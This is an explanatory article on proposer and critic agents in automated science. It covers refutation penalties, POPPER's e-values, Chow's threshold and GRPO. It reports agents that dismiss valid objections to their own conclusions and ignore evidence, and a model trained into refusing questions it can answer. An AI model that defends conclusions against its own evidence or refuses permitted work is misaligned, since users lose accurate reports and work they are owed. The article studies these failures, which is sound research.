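# Timid hypotheses and loss of novelty when critics are rewarded for refutation

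## Proposers, critics and what counts as a bold hypothesis

Automated scientific discovery is the use of AI systems, today mostly built on large language models, to do parts of a scientist's job, such as reading the literature, generating hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing results. Many of these systems divide the work among several agents, each a language model with its own instructions and tools. One common division has a proposer, which generates hypotheses, and a critic, which designs tests or arguments against them. Designers can also reward the critic for refuting a hypothesis and penalise the proposer when this happens. This refutation penalty, written λ, is meant to discourage careless claims. If it is set too high, it can also discourage surprising ones, and the proposer may drift towards hypotheses that are exact, easy to test and unsurprising to researchers in the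 field.

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a record of its system, POPPER, testing the hypothesis that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling molecule of the immune system. The testing agent first looked for physical contact between the ZAP70 protein and the proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway, and found no evidence of it (p = 1.0). A small p-value would mean that chance alone rarely produces such a result. The agent then checked whether ZAP70 activity rises and falls with that of the pathway's genes across human tissues (p = 0.0088). A third test produced no result. A fourth, on rare variants of the gene, gave p = 0.00047, and the hypothesis passed.

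Suppose a proposer had put the hypothesis forward, the budget had run out after the first test, and the proposer had been penalized λ for the failure. Next time it might propose that ZAP70 is more active in T cells than in liver cells. This claim names a gene, two cell types and a direction, and a single query to a public database could refute it. But it carries almost no risk, because immunologists have known for decades that ZAP70 works mainly in T cells and closely related cells. The claim will survive the critic's test, and nobody will learn anything from the result.

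### Why the critic is a separate agent

The division between proposers and critics has a precedent in philosophy. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) separated conceiving a theory, for which he thought no logical method exists, from testing it, for which he laid down rules. One rule is that testers should pick predictions that do not follow from current theory, "and more especially those which the current theory contradicts". If a proposer offers only what current theory already implies, a critic following this rule has nothing to test.

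A more practical reason is that language models, like people, are bad at attacking their own ideas. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The player sees three numbers that obey a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and tests the guess by proposing more triples. Someone who sees 2-4-6 and suspects "even numbers going up" will usually try 8-10-12, which fits the guess, rather than 1-2-3, which would refute it if the rule is just "going up". Most of the models did the same, and those that tried more triples against their own guess found the rule more often. Prompts borrowed from work with human subjects, such as an instruction to construct an opposite case, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. However, the rules in this study were generally broad, and when the true rule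 is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can also refute it.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to have refuted a hypothesis because no model had exceeded 85% accuracy on test data the agent itself had synthesised. In its log, the agent raised the right objection, that the synthetic data might be harder than real data, and called this plausible. It then dismissed the objection with three irrelevant arguments, even though an earlier, easier version of its data had produced 100% accuracy. The criticism changed nothing because the agent that made it was also defending the conclusion.

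*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) gives the fullest recent argument for putting refutation first. They argue that an agent writing software finds bad versions quickly because every run of the program is a test, whereas further analysis of a fixed dataset mostly adds plausible stories, since only a new experiment can rule out large classes of explanation. They gave two agents the same American health survey and required both to use defensible methods. They told one to find that vitamin D is associated with less depression and the other to find no link. Both succeeded. The first reported that each extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a standard depression questionnaire (p = 0.0006), and the second reported an effect indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.855).

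The two results conflict less than they seem to, because in the same units the second agent's confidence interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. Still, a reader who saw only one of the two write-ups would misjudge how settled the matter was, and that is enough for the argument. Fa and Culjak conclude that no claim is complete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Scientists used to skip such attempts because they took time. An agent that can produce analyses with almost no effort can produce refutation attempts just as easily, so time is no longer a reason to skip them.

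Their proposal does not require two agents, however, because the agent that wrote the analysis would also criticise it. The case for a separate critic rests on the evidence about self-criticism. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier acted on similar reasoning in *AIGS*, where they called falsification the essence of research and assigned it to a separate agent.

### How POPPER works

POPPER splits testing between two agents. A design agent receives the hypothesis, the record of earlier tests, and a description of the available datasets. The description includes column names but no data, so the agent cannot choose a test based on its result. A relevance checker, also a language model, rejects tests that are not relevant enough to the hypothesis. An execution agent then writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.

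The system converts each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that can be multiplied across tests. It can stop testing at any point without inflating the rate of false alarms. The formula is e = κ·p^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1. The ZAP70 record fits κ = 0.5, which turns a p-value of 1.0 into 0.5 and a p-value of 0.0088 into about 5.3, for a product of 2.67. After the fourth test the product was 30.78, a figure that fits the formula only if the failed third test also counted as 0.5. If the hypothesis is false, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/α is at most α. Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so ZAP70 exceeded the threshold of 10.

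When the data were scrambled to remove any real relationship, POPPER validated between 8% and 10% of hypotheses, about the false-alarm rate the theory allows. It validated between 58% and 64% of hypotheses presumed to be true. Nine computational biologists given the same task did about as well but took almost ten times as long. Removing the relevance checker raised the false-alarm rate on the interleukin-2 hypotheses from 8% to 34%.

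POPPER never refutes the hypothesis it receives. It tests the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no relationship, and labels the original hypothesis "unvalidated" if the evidence against the null is too weak. An unvalidated hypothesis may still be true, and roughly four in ten of the true hypotheses received this label. If a designer treated "unvalidated" as "refuted", proposers would incur the penalty λ for these true hypotheses. Designers have to check how often a critic produces such false refutations.

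Adding a falsification step does not always help. In *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a POPPER-style step to a plain agent that had to work out hidden laws by experiment. On a chemistry benchmark, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 75.3% with the small model Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite but fell from 87.7% to 70.4% with the newer Gemini-3.7-Flash. On a physics benchmark, both models gained about seven points. Yu and colleagues were testing their own rival method, so they had no special reason to tune this one, but a fall of seventeen points is hard to explain by lack of tuning alone.

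Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, are more sceptical of such additions in general. Across more than 25,000 runs, in 68% of the reasoning traces their agents ignored evidence they had gathered, and in only 26% did they revise a belief after a refutation. The scaffold, meaning the prompts and control code around the model, accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, while the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4%. But neither of the two scaffolds they compared included a dedicated critic, so the 1.5% does not measure the effect of adding one.

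### How rewards change the proposer

Harsh verdicts can make a proposer timid only if something carries the lesson from one hypothesis to the next. Nothing does this in POPPER, because its hypotheses come from outside. Google's AI co-scientist (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Towards an AI co-scientist*) has separate agents to generate, review and rank hypotheses, and passes what it learns from the rankings back as written feedback, with no extra training. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) pits a hypothesis generator against a scoring agent and stores the lessons as written "skills" that the generator reads next time, leaving the underlying model unchanged.

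Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. The model in training, known as the policy, assigns a probability to every output it might produce. The training program repeatedly draws a batch of outputs, gives each one a number (the reward), and adjusts the policy so that outputs scoring above the batch average become more likely and those below it less likely. The reward does not include an explanation of what was wrong with a low-scoring output. If surprising hypotheses tend to score below the average, the policy will produce fewer of them, whatever the designer intended.

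A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the DeepSeekMath paper introduced in 2024. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO compares each output only with others drawn for the same prompt. The score that drives the update, called the advantage, is

advantage of output i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

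In a group of eight hypotheses for one research question, for example, each might earn +1 for surviving the critic or −1 for being refuted (λ = 1). If the critic refutes two, the mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so each survivor gets an advantage of +0.58 and each refuted hypothesis gets −1.73. If the critic refutes only one, each survivor gets +0.38 and the refuted hypothesis gets −2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies differences in reward more when the rewards in a group vary less. If all eight survive, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group.

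GRPO is often described as needing no critic, where "critic" means a second network that older methods train to predict rewards, rather than an agent that refutes hypotheses. A proposer can therefore train with GRPO and face a refuting critic at the same time. Researchers already train idea generators this way. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) applies GRPO to research proposals, and *Debate as Reward* (2026) takes the reward from a debate among several agents.

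### Boldness, novelty, diversity and timidity

A precise hypothesis is bolder the lower its background forecast, which is the probability someone would give it from existing knowledge, without the proposer's own reasoning. When Gottweis and colleagues asked the co-scientist for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, its suggestions included binimetinib, which already had preclinical evidence, and KIRA6, which they class as a completely novel use. A pharmacologist would give binimetinib the higher probability, so KIRA6 is the bolder suggestion.

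Novelty is how far a hypothesis differs from what others have already proposed or published. Bold hypotheses are often novel, so people confuse the two properties, but a hypothesis can have one without the other. Suppose a chemist makes a new compound by adding one more link to a carbon chain, and predicts that it will boil at a higher temperature than its shorter neighbour. This claim appears nowhere in the literature, but no other chemist would bet against it. Cold fusion is an example of the reverse. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in 1989 that a palladium electrode in heavy water gave off more heat than chemistry could explain. A proposer that repeated this claim today would score nothing for novelty, but physicists would still consider it very unlikely to be true.

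Diversity is how much the hypotheses in one batch or run differ from each other. A batch might predict that smokers in a new health registry have more lung cancer than non-smokers, that a steel rail is longer in July than in January, and that tall parents in some unstudied village have taller children than short parents. These predictions are very different from each other, but they are all safe. Twenty variations on cold fusion would be bold but nearly identical.

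Timidity is a proposer's learned preference for precise, testable hypotheses that are already expected to survive. A single safe hypothesis is not a sign of timidity, since good scientists often state safe hypotheses. Novelty collapse is a sustained fall in the novelty and diversity of what a proposer produces during training or search. Timidity may cause it, but the examples of the smokers, the rail and the tall parents show that a proposer can be thoroughly timid while its output still looks varied. A proposer facing a heavy penalty can also avoid refutation in other ways, such as abstention (making no claim) or vagueness (wording a claim so loosely that no feasible test could refute it).

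Popper had an argument for why boldness is worth having, and it needs only two weather forecasts. Let a be "it will rain on Friday" and b "it will be fine on Saturday", and let ab be the forecast that asserts both. Write Ct for a statement's content, which grows with what the statement rules out, and p for its probability. Then

Ct(a) ≤ Ct(ab) ≥ Ct(b), while p(a) ≥ p(ab) ≤ p(b).

A joint forecast of rain on Friday and fine weather on Saturday tells the listener more than a forecast for either day alone, and it can be wrong in more ways, since a dry Friday or a wet Saturday would refute it. If the probability of rain on Friday is 30%, that of fine weather on Saturday is 60%, and the two are independent, the joint forecast has a probability of 18%. Popper drew the general conclusion that a theory's probability falls as its content increases, so scientists who want to know more cannot also want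 their theories to be as probable as possible.

The tide table is an obvious objection to measuring boldness by how much a hypothesis rules out. It gives the time of high water to the minute and so rules out nearly everything, yet everyone expects it to be right. Popper answers by distinguishing a statement's probability taken alone from its probability given what people already know. The tide table is very improbable taken alone, but it is close to certain given astronomy and a century of harbour records, so it adds almost nothing to what the harbour master already knows. A bold hypothesis is improbable even given existing knowledge, whereas a timid proposer produces hypotheses that, like the tide table, are precise but already expected.

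A proposer is right to drop improbable hypotheses that it has no particular reason to believe. If background forecasts are well calibrated, about ninety-five of every hundred hypotheses with a forecast of 5% are false, and a laboratory that pursued them all would waste most of its budget. Boldness is also easy to fake. Fourteen independent claims, each with a probability of 95%, have a joint probability just under one half, but nobody would call the combination daring. Novelty is lost when the proposer drops a claim for which it has a reason that is not part of existing knowledge and that raises the claim's probability from 5% to, say, 40%. Such a claim is still more likely false than true, and whether the proposer does well to put it forward depends on the penalty for a refuted claim and the reward for one that survives.

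## Calculating when a refutation penalty makes bold hypotheses unprofitable

A short calculation using the rewards and the critic's error rates shows when a proposer should offer a claim that it thinks is 40% likely to be true but that would be only 5% likely based on existing knowledge. A proposer won't necessarily become timid if the critic wrongly refutes many true hypotheses, but it may become timid even if the critic hardly ever errs.

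### The expected reward

Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, given everything the proposer knows, including its own reasoning. For the claim above, p is 0.40 even though the background forecast is 0.05. The critic refutes a true hypothesis with probability a, its false-refutation rate, and catches a false one with probability b. A hypothesis can therefore survive by being true and escaping a false refutation, or by being false and escaping detection. The survival probability adds the two:

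s = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b).

If the proposer earns G when a hypothesis survives and loses λ when the critic refutes it, then

expected reward = sG − (1 − s)λ.

With a critic that has a = 0.05 and b = 0.90, the claim with p = 0.40 survives with probability 0.38 + 0.06 = 0.44. If G and λ are both 1, its expected reward is 0.44 − 0.56 = −0.12, so the proposer would do better to abstain, which earns nothing. If G is 2 and λ is still 1, the expected reward is 0.32 and the claim is worth making.

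Setting the expected reward to zero gives the break-even survival rate:

s = λ/(G + λ).

The break-even survival rate depends only on the ratio of λ to G, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. When they are equal, a claim has to survive more than half the time to be worth making. When G is eight times λ, the threshold falls to one time in nine.

### Chow's threshold

When G = 1, the break-even rate is λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's threshold, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. Such a machine can guess at a smudged letter or reject it. The rule for choosing between them is usually cited to Chow's 1970 paper. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) says to reject whenever the best guess's probability of being right is below t, which depends on the relative penalties for error and rejection. According to *Binary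 Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow had already derived the optimal rule in 1957.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the modern form of the rule, which is to abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. The threshold λ/(1 + λ) follows from measuring every loss against a correct answer, which earns 1 point. Abstaining then loses 1 point, and a wrong answer loses 1 + λ. If the answer is right with probability q, answering loses (1 − q)(1 + λ) on average, which is less than 1 exactly when q > λ/(1 + λ).

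*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses the same arithmetic in a proposed remedy for language models that make things up. Test instructions would state a confidence target and the matching penalty. For a target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, since 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9. Some school exams have long worked this way, among them India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

Language models can learn to follow such a rule, at least roughly. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a small model to read the target in its prompt and then either answer or decline. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. That accuracy was still well below the 90% target, so the model was answering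 more often than the scoring rule justified. Training can also make a model decline too often. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, prove that under some conditions a model trained on this scoring rule drifts towards refusing everything.

Unlike an exam candidate, a proposer chooses its own questions. If λ is high, it can keep making claims, all of them above the threshold, by choosing easier questions. Chow's threshold therefore gives only the point at which a bold claim becomes worse than silence, but the proposer can become timid earlier, when a bold claim becomes worse than a safe one.

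### A safe claim against a bold one

Suppose the proposer can offer a safe claim with p = 0.95, which pays 1 if it survives, or a bold claim with p = 0.10, which pays 8. The critic again has a = 0.05 and b = 0.90. The safe claim survives with probability 0.9025 + 0.005 = 0.9075 and the bold one with probability 0.095 + 0.09 = 0.185, so the expected rewards are

safe: 0.9075 − 0.0925λ

bold: 1.48 − 0.815λ.

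With no penalty, the bold claim has the higher expected reward. But each unit increase in λ lowers its reward almost nine times as much as it lowers the safe claim's, and the two rewards are equal at λ = 0.5725/0.7225, or about 0.79. At λ = 1, the bold claim still earns 0.665 on average, but the safe claim earns 0.815, so a proposer that maximises its expected reward will offer only safe claims. The bold claim does not become worse than making no claim until λ reaches 1.82.

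The following table repeats the calculation for other critics.

| Critic | Safe claim survives | Bold claim survives | Safe claim beats bold claim when λ exceeds | Bold claim is worse than silence when λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.05, b = 0.90 | 0.9075 | 0.185 | 0.79 | 1.82 |
| a = 0.40 for bold claims only, b = 0.90 | 0.9075 | 0.150 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| a = 0.40 for both, b = 0.90 | 0.575 | 0.150 | 1.47 | 1.41 |
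| a = 0.05, b = 0.99 | 0.903 | 0.104 | safe claim wins even at λ = 0 | 0.93 |

The second critic is harsher on bold claims than on safe ones, perhaps because it counts disagreement with the textbooks as evidence against a hypothesis. This halves the penalty at which the proposer switches to safe claims.

The third critic is equally harsh on bold and safe claims. Its error rates are close to those POPPER would have if a designer treated its "unvalidated" label as "refuted". The crossover rises to 1.47 because false refutations fall on true claims, and nearly all safe claims are true. The harsher critic lowers the safe claim's survival probability from 0.9075 to 0.575, but the bold claim's only from 0.185 to 0.150. A critic that is harsher on all claims therefore doesn't necessarily make hypotheses more timid.

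In that row, though, both claims lose about 0.05 on average at λ = 1.47. A proposer that can abstain would offer bold claims until λ reached 1.41 and then offer nothing, so it would never have a reason to choose the safe claim. Only a system that requires a hypothesis in every round would push it into timidity at 1.47.

The fourth critic catches 99% of false claims, and most designers would consider it the best of the four, but the proposer plays safe against it even when refutation carries no penalty. This happens because the proposer receives the payment whenever a claim survives, whether or not it is true. Of the 1.48 that the bold claim earned against the first critic at λ = 0, only 0.76 came from true claims, and the other 0.72 came from undetected false ones. A better critic removes most of that 0.72. Against a perfect critic, the bold claim would earn 0.80 and the safe one 0.95.

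So if the two results are really worth 1 and 8, the safe claim has the higher expected value, and a proposer that chooses it is acting as the designer's own valuation implies. Under a perfect critic with no penalty, the reward for the bold claim would have to exceed 9.5 to make it the better choice. Many reward schemes give no extra reward for boldness. If every surviving hypothesis earns 1, the expected reward rises only with s, so the safest available claim maximizes it at every λ, including zero.

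### What risk aversion adds

This calculation compares average payoffs, so it applies even to a proposer who does not dislike risk. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, find the same kind of deterrence in a model of drug approval. A company decides whether to pay C for a clinical trial, which brings in R if the regulator approves the drug. In one of their examples C is 10 and R is 25, so the company either gains 15 or loses 10. With G = 15 and λ = 10, the break-even rate is 10/25, so a company that cares only about average profit will stay out whenever its chance of approval is below 40%.

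A risk-averse agent has a concave utility: each further point is worth less to it than the one before. Shi and colleagues use a standard family of such utilities, in which wealth w has the value w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) and a larger γ means more aversion. Setting γ = 0.5 makes the value proportional to the square root of wealth. Suppose that the proposer in the example starts with a balance of 2 points and values its final balance in this way. Against the first critic, the safe claim now wins once

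0.9075√3 + 0.0925√(2 − λ) > 0.185√10 + 0.815√(2 − λ),

that is, once λ exceeds about 0.13 instead of 0.79. With a starting balance of 10 points the crossover is 0.52, and with 100 points it is 0.75. Risk aversion can thus bring timidity on much sooner, but only where a single refutation is a large part of what the proposer has. A graduate student with one project is in that position and a large laboratory is not.

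In simulations by Shi and colleagues, highly risk-averse companies also respond less to a bigger prize, so raising G is a weaker remedy for them. A regulator who assumes these companies are risk-neutral may set a standard so strict that no company finds a trial worth running.

Gross and Bergstrom (2024), in *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, argue that incentives to work hard conflict with incentives to take risks because the people who reward research cannot observe how hard a scientist worked or how risky the project was. The refutation penalty has a similar weakness, since it deducts the same λ for a refuted claim whether the claim was careless or bold and well reasoned.

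Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, so the objective does not itself make a language model risk-averse. A designer can still accidentally introduce risk aversion by capping large rewards, for example to keep training stable, because a cap has the same effect as a concave utility. If the cap were 4, the bold claim in the example would earn only 0.74 with no refutation penalty (λ = 0), less than the safe claim.

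### The average claim and the best claim

So far the safe claim has done better on average, but a laboratory may not care much about averages. If it tests ten independent bold claims, each with p = 0.10, the chance that at least one is true is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Ten safe claims will almost certainly include a true one, but everybody will have expected it. If a true bold claim is worth 8 and a true safe claim 1, the best result in the bold batch is worth 5.2 on average, and the best in the safe batch about 1. At λ = 1, a proposer trained on average reward will still offer the safe batch, because it earns 8.15 in total and the bold batch earns 6.65.

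The 65% slightly overstates the chance that a true claim survives, which is 63% because the first critic wrongly refutes some true claims. If the laboratory can follow up only one survivor and has to pick it at random, its chance of picking a true claim is 45%. These figures also assume that the claims are independent. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, the chance of any success falls towards 10%, so the claims in a bold batch should rest on different assumptions.

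Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, build a training method around this difference. They define a discovery as a solution that beats the best known one, and point out that a policy can have a very low expected reward as long as it makes one discovery. They argue that a policy trained to maximize average reward can collapse to safe actions that score well. The reward function is often part of the problem too. In their example, a program's best known running time is 2,000 microseconds. Cutting it to 1,900 might take a breakthrough, but if the reward is the inverse of the running time, it rises by only about 5%.

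Their alternative is to maximise the logarithm of the average of e^(βR), where R is the reward and a larger β gives more weight to the best outcomes. This favours risk. With β = 0.5, the bold claim in the example scores higher than the safe one however large λ is, because a refuted claim adds e^(−βλ) to the average, and that term shrinks towards zero as the penalty grows but never becomes negative. The method produced a GPU program that ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. It also reuses earlier solutions as starting points, so the improvement is not due to the new objective alone. Running time can also be measured far more reliably than most critics can judge hypotheses. With a critic that lets one false claim in ten through, the same objective would reward the false claims that pass as much as true ones.

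A batch can mix bold and safe hypotheses. Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an agent that makes several attempts and keeps the best. In their simplest example, a safe action almost always yields 1/2, and a risky one yields 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. With one attempt, the safe action is twice as good on average. With two attempts, the expected best result is about 0.50 from two safe actions, 0.44 from two risky ones and 0.625 from one of each. An agent that maximises its average result per attempt would choose the safe action both times.

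Poiani and colleagues prove that an agent judged on the best of K attempts needs, in the worst case, about K times as many samples to learn a good policy, because it has to estimate small chances of large payoffs much more precisely. A designer who wants the best of ten hypotheses may therefore need ten times as much testing during training.

### Which claims the critic attacks

The error rates a and b have been fixed up to now, but a critic rewarded for refutations has its own incentives. Suppose it earns one point per refutation and has time to test only some of the hypotheses. A test refutes a bold claim with probability 0.815 and a safe one with probability 0.0925, so the critic will test the bold claims first.

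If the safe claims then go untested, they always survive and earn 1, and the crossover falls from 0.79 to 0.59. The proposer becomes more timid even though the critic is no harsher on the claims it tests.

Rewarding the critic only for correct refutations makes the imbalance worse. A test of the bold claim produces a correct refutation with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and a test of the safe claim with probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. The ratio of the bold claim's chance of earning the reward to the safe claim's rises from about nine to eighteen. A critic could even refute every bold claim without testing it and be right nine times out of ten. A designer who looked only at the critic's overall accuracy on bold claims would see nothing wrong, and would need to check separately how it treats the true ones.

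Popper's rule for testers recommends that critics target bold claims, and doing so is not harmful in itself. The harm comes from penalizing the proposer by λ each time the critic succeeds, because the claims that most deserve a test then carry the largest expected penalty.

### How much deterrence is right

There is a serious objection to treating every lost bold claim as a loss to science. In the example, a bold claim survives with probability 0.185, which includes a 0.09 probability that it is false but not refuted. So 49% of surviving bold claims are false, against about 0.5% of surviving safe ones, and a laboratory that built on the bold ones would be wrong about half the time. Without a penalty, a proposer could also make money from claims it knew to be false. Such a claim gets past the first critic one time in ten, and at a payment of 8, making it earns more than staying silent until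 λ reaches 0.89.

Some deterrence is therefore right, and the formula gives its effect. For a given penalty, the lowest p at which a claim is worth making rather than abstaining is

p = [λ/(G + λ) − (1 − b)] / (b − a).

With G = 8 and the first critic, this is about 1% at λ = 1, 10% at λ = 1.82 and 27% at λ = 4. Shi and colleagues use the same reasoning to bound the share of approvals that are false, since an agent's willingness to take part is evidence of its odds. In this example, their bound is 89% at λ = 1, 49% at λ = 1.82 and 22% at λ = 4. It holds for agents that know their own odds and care only about average reward.

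A well-chosen penalty can also separate claims that look equally bold to an outsider. Suppose the proposer has two claims that each pay 8, one that it has no special reason to believe (p = 0.10) and one supported by evidence that nobody else has used (p = 0.40). At λ = 2, the unsupported claim loses 0.15 on average, while the supported claim earns 2.40 and the safe claim earns 0.72. The proposer will therefore offer the supported claim, and only 14% of supported claims that survive criticism are false. The supported claim remains more profitable than the safe one until λ reaches 5.59.

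Shi and colleagues find this kind of sorting among their drug companies. When the regulator's p-value threshold is below about 0.16, no company runs a trial. Between 0.16 and 0.32, only companies whose drug has a 70% chance of working run one. Above 0.32, companies whose drug has a 20% chance do too.

In the example, a penalty between 0.79 and 5.59 does roughly what a designer would want, and one above 5.59 removes claims that would be valuable to science. That range is wide because the reward for bold claims is 8. If the reward were 3, the well-supported claim would become less profitable than the safe one from λ = 0.88, and if it were 2, the well-supported claim would be less profitable at any penalty. A designer who wants both a strict critic and bold hypotheses therefore has to tie the reward to how improbable the claim looked beforehand.

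Whether to drop the long shots also depends on how much follow-up the surviving claims need. Of ten claims with p = 0.10, on average about one true claim and one false claim survive the critic. If a follow-up experiment takes an afternoon, testing both is well worth it, and a penalty that suppresses such claims is too high. If the follow-up is a clinical trial, testing both may be ruinously expensive. The refutation penalty is a poor way to account for that expense, because it applies to the false claims that the critic caught, which took the laboratory only a test. The false claims that waste a trial are the ones that survived, and the proposer has already collected 8 points for each of them.

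## Why training can make a proposer more cautious than its payoffs justify

The calculations so far assumed that the proposer has accurate odds for each claim and offers the one with the highest expected reward. Training only shifts a language model step by step towards outputs that scored well, and after many steps the model can be more cautious than the payoffs justify.

The closest case that researchers have studied in detail is a question-answering model that earns 1 point for a correct answer, loses λ points for a wrong one and scores 0 for "I don't know". A proposer's safe hypothesis corresponds to "I don't know", because each is the option left to a model that avoids risk. This is an inference from one task to another, and the match is inexact because a safe hypothesis earns a positive reward and the critic still tests it.

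### A model that stops giving answers it knows

Che and colleagues proved that training can push a model towards refusing every question, even those where its chance of being right is well above Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ). Their proof needs three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average. Declining must be a separate action that the model can choose during training. The same few parameters must control the decision for every question, with an input that varies only within fixed limits, so that losses on hard questions also make the model less likely to answer easy ones. In the class of models they analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse. For example, a model with a separate parameter for each question would end up close to Chow's rule.

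Their main experiment used λ = 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. Four-fifths of the training questions were hard, with the model getting each right 15–35% of the time, and the rest were easy, with the model getting each right at least 90% of the time. Taking 25% and 95% as typical accuracies, an answer to a hard question loses 3.125 points on average and an answer to an easy one gains 0.725. Answering everything therefore loses 2.36 points per question, declining everything scores 0, and the best policy, answering only the easy questions, scores 0.145. A model that goes from answering everything to answering nothing has made 94% of the possible improvement. Training looks successful on a chart because the mean reward rises and levels off near zero.

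Such a model has little chance of gaining the rest. Let σ be the probability that it answers a given question. Training adjusts σ through an underlying number v, where σ = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), and a small change in v changes σ by σ(1 − σ) times as much. The reward therefore pushes v upwards by

push from reward = σ(1 − σ) × (average gain from answering).

The factor σ(1 − σ) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.0001 when it answers one time in ten thousand and so almost never earns points for answering.

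Developers usually guard against runaway changes with an anchor, a penalty on how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With β for the strength of the anchor and v₀ for the original value of v,

pull from anchor = σ(1 − σ) × β(v₀ − v).

The distance v₀ − v grows as the model drifts, but the factor in front of it shrinks much faster, so the anchor's pull vanishes along with the push it is meant to counter. The anchor fails because it averages over the model's current outputs, so answers the model no longer gives barely count. If the original model answered 88% of questions, declining every question adds ln(1/0.12) = 2.12 to the divergence. At a typical β of 0.01, that is a penalty of 0.02 points, while declining is worth more than 2 points in the example above.

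Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using short factual questions. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in each of three runs. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right 94–97% of the time, so it had not forgotten the answers. By step 8,000, the median was at most 0.00002, the reward's gradient was exactly zero, and the anchor's gradient was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

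A control run used the same questions, anchor and random draws, but dropped the reward signal from the hard questions. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three pairs of runs, so the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones.

A single run with a larger model of 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, and its median stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more. The median then rose between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, although the mean was only 0.65 because the model still declined many questions it could answer. The collapse is therefore not always permanent, but a developer who stopped after a few thousand steps would have missed the recovery.

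These experiments cover one family of models and short factual questions, mixed so that answering everything would lose points. The model declined by choosing a designated token, and nobody knows whether refusals in free text would behave the same way. The experiments used ordinary language models, in which the same parameters produce both the decision to answer and the answer itself, but the proof doesn't cover such models. Other groups have trained models with λ = 1 without runaway refusal. Che and colleagues reply that answering everything may not have lost points on those groups' training data.

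### What carries over to a proposer

If a safe hypothesis replaces "I don't know", the reward's push becomes σ(1 − σ) × (B − S), where σ is now the probability of proposing a bold claim, and B and S are the expected rewards of the bold and safe claims. The anchor's pull is unchanged. The factor σ(1 − σ) still approaches zero as bold claims become rare. The positive reward for safe claims makes the collapse easier to start, because it can now happen even when bold claims earn points on average, provided they earn less than safe ones.

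In the earlier example at λ = 2, an unsupported bold claim earned −0.15 on average, a well-supported one 2.40 and a safe one 0.72. Suppose that a proposer has a well-supported bold claim for one research question in five and only an unsupported one for the rest. Always being bold earns 0.36 on average, always being safe earns 0.72, and being bold only when the claim is well supported earns 1.06. A proposer that starts out bold on every question can therefore double its reward by playing safe on every question. If the same few parameters control the choice on every question, it may do this before it learns which questions deserve a bold claim. A penalty that gives a rational proposer the right incentives can therefore still work badly in training.

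Other parts of the result do not carry over. A model that always declines gets the same reward every time and has nothing left to learn from, but a proposer that makes safe claims occasionally has one refuted. With the survival probability of 0.9075 from the earlier example, all eight claims in a group survive 46% of the time. In the remaining groups, the proposer learns to avoid the safe claims that were refuted, so its claims become even safer.

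Boldness also comes in degrees, whereas saying "I don't know" is a single action. A proposer could become slightly bolder without an all-or-nothing change, so its boldness might decline more slowly or only partially. The ten-step figure comes from question answering, and there is no reason to expect it in other tasks.

### How group normalisation can erase the stakes

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of a group's rewards did not cause the collapse in these experiments, because Che and colleagues used a method without it. Adding that division creates a separate problem.

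Suppose that in a group of eight outputs, seven are "I don't know" and one is an answer. The answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the penalty and cancels it. With one answer in a group of G outputs, the advantage is ±√(G − 1). The effective penalty is therefore one, whatever penalty the designer chose, and Chow's threshold moves to 50%.

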